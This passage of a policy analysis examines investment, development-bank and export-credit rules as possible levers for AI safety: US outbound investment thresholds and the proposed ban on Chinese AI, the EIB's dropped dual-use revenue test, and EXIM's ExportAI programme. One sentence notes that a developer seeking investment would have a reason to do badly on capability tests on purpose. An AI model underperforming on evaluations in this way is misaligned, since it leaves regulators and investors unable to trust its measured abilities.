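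The timing matters as much as the classification. If the fund invested in March and the start-up approached the police in September, the investment stays lawful unless the fund knew, or should have known, of the plan when it invested. If the March pitch documents named the police as a future customer, the fund probably broke the law. The fund has no duty to monitor the company after closing. One commenter wanted investors to report when a company later moved into prohibited work, but the Treasury Department declined to require this, citing the compliance burden.

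This is a serious gap, because the start-up can spend the fund's money on a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have barred the investment if it had come first. A loan with conditions on every instalment would at least stop the later payments. The Treasury suggested something similar for investors in convertible notes, who may be legally unable to convert them after the company changes course. It said they could get contractual promises about the company's future activities.

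### What the investor has to find out

An investor is responsible for what it knew and for what it could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". The Treasury considers what questions the investor asked, what contractual assurances it sought, whether it checked public sources and commercial databases, and whether it deliberately avoided learning relevant facts. Evasive answers from the company, or a refusal to give assurances, count as warning signs.

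A safety covenant could usefully copy this standard instead of covering only the dangers the developer knows about. The developer would then be responsible for any danger that reasonable testing would have found.

An investor can roughly check a claim about compute if it knows how many chips the developer used and for how long:

*operations* ≈ *chips* × *operations per second per chip* × *utilisation* × *seconds*

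For example, 1,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), perform about 10^24 operations. The start-up's run of 3 × 10^24 would take them about three months. If the company says it used 10^22 operations but rented those chips for a whole quarter, the investor should ask what else the chips were used for. The investor still has to get these figures from the company or its cloud provider, and Part 850 requires no independent audit.

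The Treasury has enforced the rule at least once. The National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) reports a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, an American company whose Chinese fund invested $92,478 in the robotics and AI company Noematrix in April 2025. The investment itself was apparently legal, but Amidi did not report it. The penalty was a little over half the maximum, which Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) gives as the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the deal. The Treasury found the deal through its own market monitoring, which few private lenders could match.

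It is hard to tell how many other investors failed to report. The Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in about 21 months, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The Treasury's 2024 estimate of 318 a year, or about 560 over the same period, was a deliberate upper bound, so the shortfall doesn't prove evasion. Investors may have lost interest in China or decided that the deals weren't worth the paperwork.

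### Public shares and passive investors

The largest exception is for publicly traded securities, on any exchange and in any currency. Under Part 850, an American pension fund can buy shares in Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, however much compute Alibaba uses. The rule also exempts American index funds and mutual funds, commitments of up to $2 million to a pooled fund, and larger commitments if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for covered deals. The Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

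The exception for publicly traded shares also covers some newly issued ones. McDermott's *OISP’s publicly traded securities exception, COINS Act* describes Treasury guidance under which an American bank underwriting a listed company's further offering can acquire the new shares if they are interchangeable with those already trading. A listed Chinese developer can therefore still raise new money with American help, while a private one of the same size may not be able to.

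Investors lose these exceptions if they get rights beyond "standard minority shareholder protections". The examples in Part 850 include a veto over the sale of all the company's assets and the right to buy enough new shares to avoid dilution. A veto over releasing a dangerous model is not among them and would probably exceed the standard protections. An American investor that asked a listed Chinese developer for a safety veto or a board seat could therefore make the investment illegal, while a passive shareholder would remain exempt. The rule reflects the Treasury's concern about American expertise, but it leaves American shareholders with little influence over the safety of Chinese AI.

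### The proposal of October 2026

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new regulations under the Act (published 26 October, 91 Fed. Reg. 67396). They refer to "SI systems" because an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Despite the name, the term is not limited to powerful systems and would include an app that makes predictions.

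According to *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the central change would ban Americans from making covered investments in any covered company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's capabilities or purpose. The compute thresholds, end-use tests and notifiable tier for AI would all disappear.

The Treasury gives two reasons. It thinks that no one test or number can reliably tell advanced models from the rest at present, and that a system's end uses have become harder to separate. On the first point, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI*, it notes that developers now improve models in ways that a count of training operations captures poorly, using synthetic data (training material generated by another model) and new methods of post-training (further training after the main run).

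The definition of "develop" would also expand to cover work done through affiliates and "high-level oversight, direction, approval, conceptual input, or strategic planning", so a holding company that steers a subsidiary's AI work could itself be a developer. A company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model, for example by selling an agent built on it, would also be a developer. The only express exception is for companies that use or fine-tune an off-the-shelf system (train it further on their own data) strictly for internal, non-commercial purposes.

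| Investment in a Chinese company | Part 850 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Private start-up with a general-purpose model, 3 × 10^24 operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| The same start-up, offering the model for mass surveillance | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Private tutoring company with its own small model, 10^22 operations | Outside | Prohibited |
| Private company selling an office agent built on another company's model | Usually outside | Prohibited |
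| Private manufacturer that fine-tunes a bought-in model for its own accounts | Outside | Outside |
| Ordinary exchange-traded shares in a large AI developer | Excepted | Excepted |

K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the exception for public shares would remain, so the ban would fall mainly on private companies and venture deals. The tutoring company would lose access to American venture capital, while Americans could still buy Alibaba's shares. That is a strange result for a national security rule, but it follows from the view that the danger lies in the help investors give.

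The proposal isn't yet law. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the Act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027. Part 850 remains in force in the meantime. The new rules would not apply to deals that close before the rules take effect. The Treasury "particularly welcomes feedback" on the AI ban and on alternatives that would serve the same purpose.

### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Companies spend more on training each year, so ordinary models come to exceed it. Researchers also learn to get more capability out of each operation, so capable models can fall below it.

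Invented but plausible rates show how quickly this can happen. Suppose that ordinary commercial models use four times as much compute each year, and that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. If an ordinary model took 10^24 operations to train at the end of 2024, its successor two years later would take 1.6 × 10^25, which puts a routine product in the prohibited tier. A model near the frontier in 2024 that took 2 × 10^25 operations could be matched with 5 × 10^24 by the end of 2026, so an investment in a new developer with the same ability would only have to be reported.

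No single new number fixes both errors, because raising the threshold lets more capable models through and lowering it catches more harmless ones. The choice depends on what the threshold is for. A government that wants to keep a rival behind the leading models should raise it as those models advance. A lender worried that a model could help someone make a biological weapon should lower it over time, because that ability is just as dangerous when it takes less compute to develop. The lower threshold will catch more harmless models every year, so the lender will eventually need another test to separate them from the dangerous ones.

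Part 850 sets thresholds for the quantity of computing power used to train an AI system, but its wording leaves unclear whether the operations that produced synthetic training data also count. This matters because a small company can train its model on the output of a much larger model and gain some of that model's ability.

In 2024 the Treasury Department expected the compute thresholds to need updating. The rule requires the Secretary to reassess them periodically and to change them by public notice, and the department promised to consider better measures of capability as they became available. It seems never to have changed the thresholds. Funding may be part of the reason. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) reports that Congress authorised up to $150 million for the programme, while the Treasury requested seven new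 staff and less than $10 million.

The problem with end uses is harder because no update can fix it. A general-purpose model that drafts school lessons can also sort intercepted messages, so its developer needs no separate military version. The developer can easily avoid disclosing its intentions, too. Norway's government faced a similar problem when it tried to distinguish cloud services offered to everyone from systems built for armies.

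Still, the Treasury's reasons probably don't fully explain the ban. The 2024 rule already rested on the view that Beijing can compel private companies to hand over their technology. If that is right, the developer's intentions never mattered much, and a general ban made as much sense then as it does now. The Treasury considered one then but chose not to propose it, because it expected the economic impact to be "significantly greater". Washington's attitude to Chinese AI has hardened since, and that may have mattered as much as synthetic data.

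### The case for keeping thresholds

The proposed ban will not go out of date in the same way, because it does not try to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones. That may be acceptable to a government that wants to slow a rival's whole industry, but it would make the ban useless as a safety condition, since a financier that wants to change a company's behaviour has to offer money to companies that behave well. A Chinese developer could publish its test results, refuse police contracts and delay a risky release, and it would still be ineligible for American venture capital unless it stopped developing AI or went public.

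Under the ban, lawyers will also have to determine when using AI becomes developing it, rather than how large a model is. According to the National Law Review's article on the Chinese AI ban, the proposal leaves open whether a company that simply puts another company's model into a commercial product counts as a developer. As more software includes AI, that question will apply to more of the economy, so the ban's scope will expand over time even without a numerical threshold.

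The Treasury's own sentence about measures is an argument against relying on a single one. A rule could combine several, for example by treating a model as advanced if it exceeds a compute threshold, reaches a set score on a published test, or comes within some distance of the best American models. A developer could then avoid the rule only by staying below all of them. Models quickly master published tests, but drafters can replace the tests each year. A developer that wanted investment would also have a reason to do badly on them on purpose.

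Under the Act, the Treasury could have kept Part 850's structure and published new compute thresholds every year. K&L Gates notes that the Act does not require a flat ban and lets the Treasury set technical parameters for both prohibited and notifiable AI. Covington (2025), another law firm, quotes a clause that authorises the department to amend or streamline the existing regulations after public comment.

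A better compromise might be to require a notice for every covered investment in a Chinese AI developer, with no threshold, and to keep the ban for a narrower group. The government would then see the whole market, and a mistake about a company's tier would do much less harm. In 2024 the Treasury refused to exempt medical and automotive robots from notification because it wanted to see those deals, but under the proposal it would no longer get any notices about AI. The Treasury estimates that a notice takes 50 hours at $221 to $290 an hour, so each one costs $11,050 to $14,500, which is 12% to 16% of an investment the size of Amidi's. A shorter form for small deals would reduce that cost.

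Private financiers can use compute thresholds more safely than the Treasury did, because they can revise a contract without writing new regulations. A lender could reset the threshold at each instalment and use it only to decide which developers need outside testing. A threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten would then cause unnecessary or missed tests, a much smaller mistake than banning investment in a harmless company. Safety laws such as California's SB 53 use compute similarly, to identify developers that have extra duties.

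## The European Investment Bank and dual-use technology

Most public development banks rely on a short exclusion list and seldom measure anything as technical as training compute. The lists below reflect concerns about ethics, the environment and the banks' reputations, and none contains a rule on AI safety. The European Investment Bank (EIB), which lends on behalf of the European Union, is still a useful case for AI because it used to apply a percentage test to dual-use projects and dropped it in 2024.

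### How an exclusion list works

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies in developing countries, has one of the simplest exclusion lists. Its main list (IFC, 2007) has seven items, including weapons, tobacco, gambling and drift nets longer than 2.5 km. Another item covers anything illegal in the host country or under international agreements, so its scope changes with the law.

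The IFC's exclusions for weapons, tobacco, gambling and most alcohol don't apply to project sponsors who are "not substantially involved", meaning that the activity is "ancillary to a project sponsor's primary operations". A hotel group with a small casino could therefore qualify for the exception. The IFC gives no percentage, so a company can't keep its casino just below a known limit, but it also can't be sure it qualifies before it applies. The IFC can also relax the list under a "reasonableness test" when a project would do a great deal for development.

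Product categories like these work for casinos and fishing nets, which stay the same from year to year. The IFC notes only one amendment to the list, which removed radioactive materials in December 2025.

### What the European lists say about software

The EU's member states own the EIB. Its subsidiary, the European Investment Fund (EIF), invests in venture capital and private equity funds and guarantees loans to small companies. The EIB and EIF follow the same list of thirteen excluded activities, which the EIB (2026) reissued in April. No item on it mentions software, access to computer networks, surveillance or AI.

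Some of the bank's exclusions could still apply to an AI company indirectly. The first covers activities that host country law prohibits. In an EU country, this would include the few uses of AI that the AI Act bans outright, such as scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database. The second covers weapons and ammunition everywhere, and military or police equipment outside the EU. If "equipment" includes software, the bank could therefore finance a face-tracking system for the police in Poland but probably not in Kenya.

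The previous list, from July 2022, had a clause that fit surveillance much better. It excluded projects that "result in limiting people's individual rights and freedom, or violation of human rights", and gave prisons and forced labour as examples (EIB, 2022). A loan officer could have applied those words to a system for tracking protesters. The current list keeps the examples but drops the general clause. The bank's separate environmental and social policy may still cover such a project, but the test is no longer on the list that applicants are likely to read first.

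Under its own undated policy on exclusions and restrictions, the EIF restricts companies whose main activity is developing or selling equipment "dedicated to military/police use". This policy also has no item on software or networks. The restriction is hard to reconcile with the rules for defence funds that both boards approved in 2026, so the newer rules presumably prevail.

AI and surveillance appear in the bank's documents as things it wants to fund. The EIB's *Strengthening Europe's security and defence industry* lists artificial intelligence, drones and intrusion detection as eligible, and mentions a €300 million credit line through the French bank BPCE for small companies in fields that include surveillance. The bank has also lent €12 million to Siren, an Irish company that makes software for law enforcement, intelligence and cybersecurity.

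Lists are even cruder when a bank lends through other banks, because the local bank does the checking. To simplify the checks, the 2022 rules identified some excluded sectors by the codes statisticians use to classify businesses. This works for mining or desalination but would work badly for AI, since a company that writes software for schools and one that writes software for breaking into phones could both be classified under computer programming. The EIB wrote these exclusions into side letters to its loan contracts, which gave it a contractual right to enforce them.

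### The 50% test

Until 2024 the EIB would finance a dual-use project only if most of the project's revenue was expected to come from civilians. Slides that the EIB (2024) presented that February set the threshold at more than 50% of forecast revenue, counting only the project's revenue and not that of the company behind it. The slides also list early-stage research and enabling technologies, apparently as a second way to qualify, since such work often has no revenue to forecast.

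The bank said it did not finance purely military projects because its own exclusion list ruled them out and because many buyers of its bonds avoided issuers involved in military activity. The second reason was serious because the bank raises its funds on the capital markets.

Because the bank tested the project rather than the borrower, it could lend to large arms companies. In November 2022 it lent €260 million to Leonardo, the Italian defence group, for research on helicopters, electronics and cybersecurity. In its slides on defence lending, the EIB Group (2025) describes the technologies as applicable to products with "prevailing civil applications". Testing the project is sensible if a bank wants to support civilian research wherever it happens, but it also lets a company choose the project's boundaries.

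A hypothetical example illustrates how the percentage works. A company sells one AI model that steers drones when satellite signals fail. Farms pay €10,000 per licence to survey crops with it, and armies pay €20,000 per licence to use it for reconnaissance.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm licences | 600, worth €6.0m | 660, worth €6.6m |
| Army licences | 200, worth €4.0m | 495, worth €9.9m |
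| Total revenue | €10.0m | €16.5m |
| Civilian share of revenue | 60% | 40% |
| Civilian share of licences | 75% | 57% |

The company passes in the first year and fails in the second, although the model is the same and more farms are using it. The test requires civilian revenue to exceed military revenue, so a company with steady farm sales can fail just because a war has led armies to buy more.

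The result also depends on price. If the armies had negotiated their second-year licences down to €13,000, military revenue would have been €6.4 million and the company would have passed with 51%, with just as many soldiers using the model. Under a test based on licences, the company would have passed in both years at either price.

Because the EIB tested a forecast, a company that borrowed in the first year would presumably have kept its loan, while a competitor that applied a year later with the same model would have been refused. The borrower also supplies the forecast, and has a reason to be optimistic about sales to farms.

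A drafter could make the result steadier, but only to a degree. Averaging the two years gives a civilian share of 47.5%, so the company still fails. Removing eligibility only after two years below 40% would keep the company eligible for now, but would mostly postpone the problem if army sales kept growing.

The test has a more basic weakness as a safety criterion, because it measures who pays for a product and not what the product can do. Like the revenue share that Norway's government asked about, it also favours large companies, since a small specialist can fail the test after one army contract that would barely affect a frontier developer's result.

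### Dropping the test in 2024

Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the test politically difficult to defend. In March 2024 fourteen EU leaders wrote to the bank and EU officials to complain that the bank's security and defence finance was limited to dual-use projects (the letter is reproduced in L24's *Joint letter by 14 EUCO members on EIB's security and defence financing*). The European Council then asked the bank to adapt its lending policy and its definition of dual-use goods while protecting its ability to raise money.

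Nadia Calviño, the bank's president, presented a plan to finance ministers on 12 April. The EIB (2024) said that waiving the test would bring it into line with other public financial institutions, which fund equipment with both civilian and defensive military or police uses. Its examples included reconnaissance, surveillance, border control and drones. It also wanted to speed up lending and make it easier for European defence companies to get finance. These are reasons for lending more, and the bank doesn't seem to have argued that the test gave arbitrary results, although it could have.

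The bank's board adopted the plan on 8 May, according to a filing by the EIB (2024) for American investors. Under the new rules, a borrower had to provide evidence of a "credible civilian use case". The EIB explained in its answers to common questions that it required no minimum civilian share of revenue or users, and that one "current or potential" civilian application was enough.

That standard is probably too weak to exclude much AI. A tank has no obvious civilian use, but software that recognises vehicles, translates intercepted messages or plans routes almost always does. A developer that sells only to armies could still meet the standard by naming a possible civilian customer, such as a farm.

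Small companies that borrowed through local banks still faced a version of the old test, which allowed them to be "partly, but not mainly" in defence. The hypothetical drone company could therefore have borrowed directly from the EIB in its second year, but probably not through its local bank.

### Purely military projects in 2025 and weapons makers in 2026

Despite the waiver, members of the European Parliament's defence committee called the bank too timid in February 2025, according to Agence Europe's *We are not a Ministry of Defence, we are a bank*, and the French liberal Nathalie Loiseau asked for a review of the exclusions.

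On 21 March 2025 the board widened the rules again so that excluded activities would be "as limited as possible in scope". The EIB could now finance barracks, military vehicles, drones and other military equipment, with no preset limit on the total. It said it was following proposals that EU leaders had endorsed two weeks earlier. Projects inside the EU no longer needed a civilian use to qualify.

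The EIB's *Minutes of the meeting held in Luxembourg on Friday, 21 March 2025* (2025) contain no discussion of the defence rules, and a bracketed ellipsis replaces one of the items that the board approved under strategy and policy. The public therefore can't find out what the directors said about the rules. Norway's Council on Ethics, by contrast, published its full reasoning on each company.

In April 2026 the EIB and EIF boards changed how the list applies to funds that specialise in security and defence. Such a fund must now put at least two thirds of its invested capital into businesses with no activity in weapons and ammunition (EIB, 2026). The rest may go to businesses that are involved in them, if those businesses are in the EU or in a European Free Trade Association country such as Norway.

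A €300 million fund could therefore invest up to €100 million in weapons makers. The percentage test has in effect returned, but it now applies to the fund's whole portfolio. Within that third, it makes no difference whether a company earns 1% or 100% of its revenue from weapons. The fund can also exceed the limit without buying anything. Suppose it has €90 million in weapons makers and €30 million in the drone company, which then starts making armed drones. The total rises to €120 million, and it is unclear from the published rule whether the fund would have to sell.

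The boards' reasons are again hard to find. The EIF's *Minutes of meeting dated 23 April 2026* (2026) describe the changes as "clarifications" and classify the record of the decision as strictly confidential.

The drone company's position under each version of the rules for loans is as follows.

| Rule for loans inside the EU | Year 1 (60% civilian) | Year 2 (40% civilian) |
|---|---|---|
| Until May 2024: most forecast project revenue is civilian | Eligible | Refused |
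| From May 2024, direct loan: credible civilian use | Eligible | Eligible |
| From May 2024, through a local bank: not mainly in defence | Eligible | Probably refused |
| From March 2025: no weapons or ammunition | Eligible, unless the model counts as part of a weapon | The same |

### Were the objectors right?

Thirty campaign groups had opposed the change before it happened. Their letter, ENAAT's *Urgent call to keep defence spending out of the EIB's scope* (2024), argued that a wider definition of dual use would start a dynamic in which arms spending became "increasingly dominant" in the bank's portfolio, at the expense of climate and social projects. (ENAAT is the European Network Against Arms Trade.)

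They were right about the direction. Purely military projects became eligible less than a year after the board waived the revenue test, and funds with stakes in weapons makers became eligible thirteen months later. In June 2026 the EIB Group reported that its security and defence financing had quadrupled in 2025 to more than €4 billion. That is still far from "dominant", at about 4% of the group's record €100 billion of financing, and the target for 2026 is 5% of its business in the EU.

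Shortly before the April 2024 plan, Merrick (2024), in *'Critical moment' as EIB wrestles over move into weapons financing*, quoted a warning that the bank could lose clients and credibility if it lifted its ban on financing military equipment. The EIB had also feared losing bond buyers. There is little sign of this so far. According to the EIF's minutes, by April 2026 recent EIB bond issues in euros and dollars had attracted a record order book. Demand for very safe bonds also depends on other factors, including how nervous investors are, so this doesn't prove that no buyers left. But it suggests that a public bank can change its exclusions considerably without damaging its funding, which is also relevant to a bank that wants to make them stricter.

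Counter Balance, a campaign group that monitors the EIB, objects to where the products end up. Its *Military support to Israel from the EIB* cites research that found €1.23 billion in EIB loans to Leonardo and Rolls-Royce, which the researchers linked to weapons deliveries to Israel. After the EIB lent Deutsche Bank €500 million for defence companies, the group's *Calviño Praises Increased Corporate and Defence Lending at EIB Board of Governors* (2025) acknowledged that the money could not pay for weapons but noted that it could pay for other military equipment.

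The restriction on weapons may also achieve less than it appears to. The current list allows the final recipients of EIB money to be involved in weapons as long as the financing "does not support these activities". A company that has set aside €10 million of its own for civilian research can borrow €10 million from the bank for that research and spend its own money on missiles instead. The bank's records would correctly show that the loan went to civilian research, even though it freed up money for weapons. A lender can prevent this only by setting conditions for the whole company, which the EIB's list avoids doing.

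### When software counts as a weapon

Since March 2025, whether the bank will finance military AI inside the EU has depended mostly on the term "weapons and ammunition", which the list doesn't define. Missiles are clearly weapons and barracks clearly aren't, but the invented navigation model is harder to classify once an army installs it in a drone that carries explosives. The drone company may not know about this use, and the file it sold is the same one that farms use.

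A public bank could exclude software that a company designs or adapts to guide munitions or select targets. This would follow the Norwegian Red Cross's proposal on autonomous weapons, which names the software functions that matter. The drone company would stay eligible while it sold the same model to everyone, but would lose its eligibility if it built a version for exploding drones. If the bank treated only the finished drone as a weapon, it could fund nearly all military AI, including software that selects targets. Treating any component as part of the weapon would make the farm model ineligible as soon as one army misused it.

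In addition to revenue, the bank would have to ask about design documents and custom work for military customers. This would take more staff time than checking a percentage, but the result would change only when the product changed.

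## Export credit for AI in the United States

The EIB checks whether a project is eligible before it lends. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), the American export credit agency, has an older rule under which buyers of dual-use products usually have to report every year on how they use them until they have repaid the money. When Congress allowed these deals in 1994, it was worried about military use, not AI safety. In May 2026 EXIM started a programme to finance exports of American AI, but the rule would probably not apply to most of them.

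### Why a buyer wants the guarantee

EXIM's main tools are direct loans to foreign buyers of American goods, guarantees on bank loans to those buyers, insurance for exporters and banks against non-payment, and guarantees on loans that exporters take out to fill their orders (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Under a guarantee, EXIM pays the bank if the buyer doesn't. The bank is then relying on the US government's credit and can charge much less interest. Suppose a government wants to borrow $100 million for an AI data centre, and banks would charge it 10% without a guarantee and 6% with one. The guarantee saves it $4 million in the first year, minus EXIM's fee. A guarantee can also let a government buy a data centre when no bank would otherwise lend to it at any interest rate.

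A large, profitable cloud company can already borrow cheaply, so a loan guarantee from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) is worth little to it. EXIM therefore has the most power to impose conditions on buyers with poor credit.

### What ExportAI offers

EXIM's board approved the ExportAI Initiative by three votes to none on 21 May 2026 (Fang and Fu, *US Export Credit Agency Passes AI Initiative*, 2026). Three members is the quorum for the five-seat board. EXIM's *Agenda of the Open and Closed Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026) lists the item as the "AI Strategic Advantage Initiative", with no review needed. The aircraft deals on the same agenda required public notice and comment. Large AI deals presumably will too, since the board approved a policy rather than a particular loan. EXIM now calls the programme ExportSI, following the September 2026 order on "super intelligence".

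The programme offers insurance and loan guarantees for medium-term deals, and direct loans and guarantees for long-term ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026) gives cloud systems and cybersecurity tools as examples of shorter or medium-term purchases, and a foreign data centre as a long-term one. Chips, cooling equipment, data labelling, AI models and finished applications are eligible.

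EXIM normally limits its support according to how much of the product is American, which is a problem for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. ExportAI's main new benefit is that it counts some of this foreign content. On its programme page, EXIM puts the gain at more than $80 million in what appears to be an example deal, which would raise support by about a third, from roughly $240 million to $320 million. EXIM has also replaced detailed certificates of where the parts come from with a simpler statement by the exporter.

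### Which conditions apply

The firmest condition is an export licence, the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a particular buyer. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department would have to approve licences for sensitive technology, such as Nvidia's advanced chips, before EXIM could sign a deal. This resembles a condition precedent in a loan contract, except that a separate agency decides whether the borrower has met it.

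The licence is mostly a check on whether chips might reach China or another rival's military. The list of countries that need one changes, and Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that a new rule in November added five. Licensing has also affected private lenders. Banks arranging a chip loan in Indonesia now need clearance from Commerce before they can resume work, according to Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny*. Software that needs no licence would avoid this check.

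Commerce also decides which exports qualify for the generous treatment of foreign parts through the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of AI technology. Chinese companies and technologies are ineligible, and a standing package must include computer hardware, data storage, models, applications and cybersecurity measures, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* reports that Commerce received 78 applications, reviewed them against national security, foreign policy and program requirements, and selected 33 groups in November.

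The cybersecurity requirement comes closest to a safety condition. It should make a buyer's data centre harder to break into, but it does not restrict how the buyer uses it. The programme also speeds up licence reviews for the selected groups, and those reviews are the only check that could stop a dangerous sale.

EXIM's programme page and launch announcement contain no conditions on safety testing, human rights or how the buyer uses the system. Both describe the technology as "trusted" without defining the word. EXIM still requires a reasonable assurance of repayment. A foreign government could therefore get a guarantee to buy models from a frontier developer that has no safety framework, if the government's credit is good enough and Commerce raises no objection.

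EXIM could not easily add a human rights condition by itself. Under a 1978 amendment to its charter, it may refuse an application for non-commercial reasons only if the president finds that refusing would serve the national interest in areas such as terrorism, nuclear proliferation or human rights. The board would therefore need a presidential finding to refuse an application because of the buyer's surveillance plans. The charter lets the board refuse a project on environmental grounds without asking the president, and Congress could extend that exception to some uses of AI.

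### Deals since the vote

EXIM doesn't seem to have closed a deal under ExportAI as of early December 2026. The most advanced candidate is a data centre in El Salvador that would use equipment from Dell and Nvidia. E&N's *EE.UU. considera financiar centros de datos en El Salvador* reports that EXIM and the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government development bank, are discussing ways to finance it. An EXIM spokesperson said the agency had not approved or committed to anything. The Salvadoran state would own the centre, and construction would start in the first half of 2027 if the project gets the financing.

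Infobae's *Estados Unidos impulsa un proyecto de inteligencia artificial* (2026) lists hospital records, tax collection and public security coordination among the centre's planned uses, and says that police records would be held in the country. Salvadoran police have arrested tens of thousands of people under a state of emergency that began in 2022. A lender interested in human rights would want to know whether police will use the centre to help decide whom to arrest. E&N's earlier article *El Salvador* reports that the official catalogue entry doesn't yet specify which public bodies would use it.

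EXIM has already financed a similar project. In May 2026 it gave an award to the company behind a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire that will be the hub for the government's digital systems (EXIM 2026). A $66 million guarantee that EXIM's board approved in August 2025, nine months before ExportAI, appears to be for this project.

### The case for speed

EXIM argues that America will lose markets if it moves slowly. When it launched ExportAI, EXIM (2026) said it wanted American technology in use around the world "before our competitors can gain ground". The main competitor is China, whose state also finances projects overseas. Alper and Nellis noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a free model tailored to Huawei's chips, so a buyer could soon get hardware and software without any American supplier.

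There is also a reasonable safety argument for this. If a government is going to build an AI data centre anyway, Washington will have more influence over one that runs on American chips and needs American licences and support. But that only helps if Washington uses its influence, and ExportAI has no terms on how buyers use what they buy.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the wider Commerce programme and want the administration to treat it as economic statecraft, not as a way of approving "deals industry would pursue anyway". This matters for conditions as well as value for money. A buyer that would go ahead without EXIM can turn down the guarantee if EXIM asks for something inconvenient, but it has good reason to accept if the deal depends on the guarantee, as it may in El Salvador.

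Conditions also need not delay a deal much. Testing a model or investigating a police force before signing would take months, but a promise to report each year on how the system is used adds only a few paragraphs to the contract, and the reporting happens after delivery.

### EXIM's older rule for dual-use products

EXIM already has experience with such promises. The law generally bars it from financing "defense articles", which its military policy defines by the buyer, the item and its intended use. EXIM presumes that anything it finances for a military organisation, or that is designed primarily for military use, is a defence article until someone proves otherwise. Ambulances, hospital supplies and small boats for routine border patrol are exempt.

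The dual-use exception allows EXIM to finance a defence article if there is convincing evidence that it is non-lethal and that the buyer will use it mainly for civilian activities. EXIM must find that the buyer has a genuine civilian need and that this need is the main reason for the purchase. This test is much stricter than the EIB's 2024 rule, under which one potential civilian application was enough. It is also better than the EIB's old revenue test, because it depends on what the buyer does with the product.

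Both of the agency's conditions would be hard to apply to AI. Targeting software doesn't explode, so a drafter would have to decide whether it is "non-lethal". The buyer's identity matters even more, as these hypothetical sales show. The right-hand column is an interpretation of the published policy, not a ruling by EXIM.

| Sale | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| An army buys servers to manage its own personnel | Defence article with a military use, so ineligible |
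| An army buys translation software mainly for disaster relief | Eligible as dual-use, with reports until repayment |
| An army hospital buys software that reads X-rays | Probably exempt as medical equipment, with no dual-use reports |
| A communications ministry buys a data centre and reserves 40% of it for the army | Eligible as dual-use, with reports until repayment |
| The same ministry buys it for civilian use, and the army moves in two years later | Probably an ordinary export, with no dual-use reports that would reveal the change |
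| A civilian police force buys software that tracks faces across a city | Outside the dual-use rule; a separate policy on security forces applies |

Police use is the most worrying case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export-Import Bank* (2014) that EXIM does not regard helicopters sold to a civilian police force as defence articles. By the same logic, the annual reports would not cover the public security uses planned in El Salvador, however much AI they involved.

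### What buyers had to report

EXIM used its dual-use authority three times in fiscal year 2012, after nine years without using it. It lent money to the French company Eutelsat for a satellite, guaranteed $922 million of financing for three Mexican government satellites, and guaranteed a loan for construction equipment that Cameroon's military engineers would use.

The contracts required up to three kinds of report. Progress reports covered construction and delivery, and technical operating reports covered the product once it was in use. The governments of Mexico and Cameroon also had to certify, within three months of the end of each year, that the product was used mainly for civilian purposes. Mexico had to list the tasks its satellites performed and the number of ground terminals the military used. EXIM could inspect the records, but Mexico could refuse an inspection it considered a breach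 of national security.

A borrower that failed to comply had 30 or 45 days to fix the problem before EXIM could declare a default. By July 2014 EXIM had received only two of more than a dozen monthly reports from Eutelsat. Some of Mexico's information was more than a year late and arrived only after GAO had begun its review and EXIM had followed up with the Mexican government. Cameroon's report left out the required percentages of civilian and military use. EXIM had made no inspections. Its officials told GAO that declaring a default was usually not the best option for problems such as late reports, especially when the borrower was a government.

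They were probably right, but the contracts had no milder penalty, so borrowers had little reason to hurry. In 2015 EXIM told its engineers to remind buyers before each deadline, to alert the agency's lawyers within 30 days of a missed deadline, and to decide every year whether each buyer had complied. GAO later found that EXIM had sometimes decided before the documents arrived.

The reports also depend on what the buyer counts. Mexico reported that 60% of its terminals were civilian and 40% military, but this doesn't measure how much each terminal was used. Suppose an AI data centre has 10,000 chips. Civilian ministries have 7,000 that are busy 30% of the time, and the army has 3,000 that are busy 90% of the time. Civilians then have 70% of the chips but do only 44% of the computing (2,100 out of 4,800), so the centre passes a test based on chips and fails one based on computing.

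It is also much easier to check how satellites are used than how computers are used. Once the satellite was in orbit, Eutelsat could certify that nobody could change the use of its six military transponders (the devices that relay signals). The operator of a data centre can switch chips from processing hospital records to processing intercepted phone calls in minutes, and an annual report would include only what the operator chose to disclose. A lender financing AI would need usage logs or an inspector with access to the system.

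### Conditions that end with the loan

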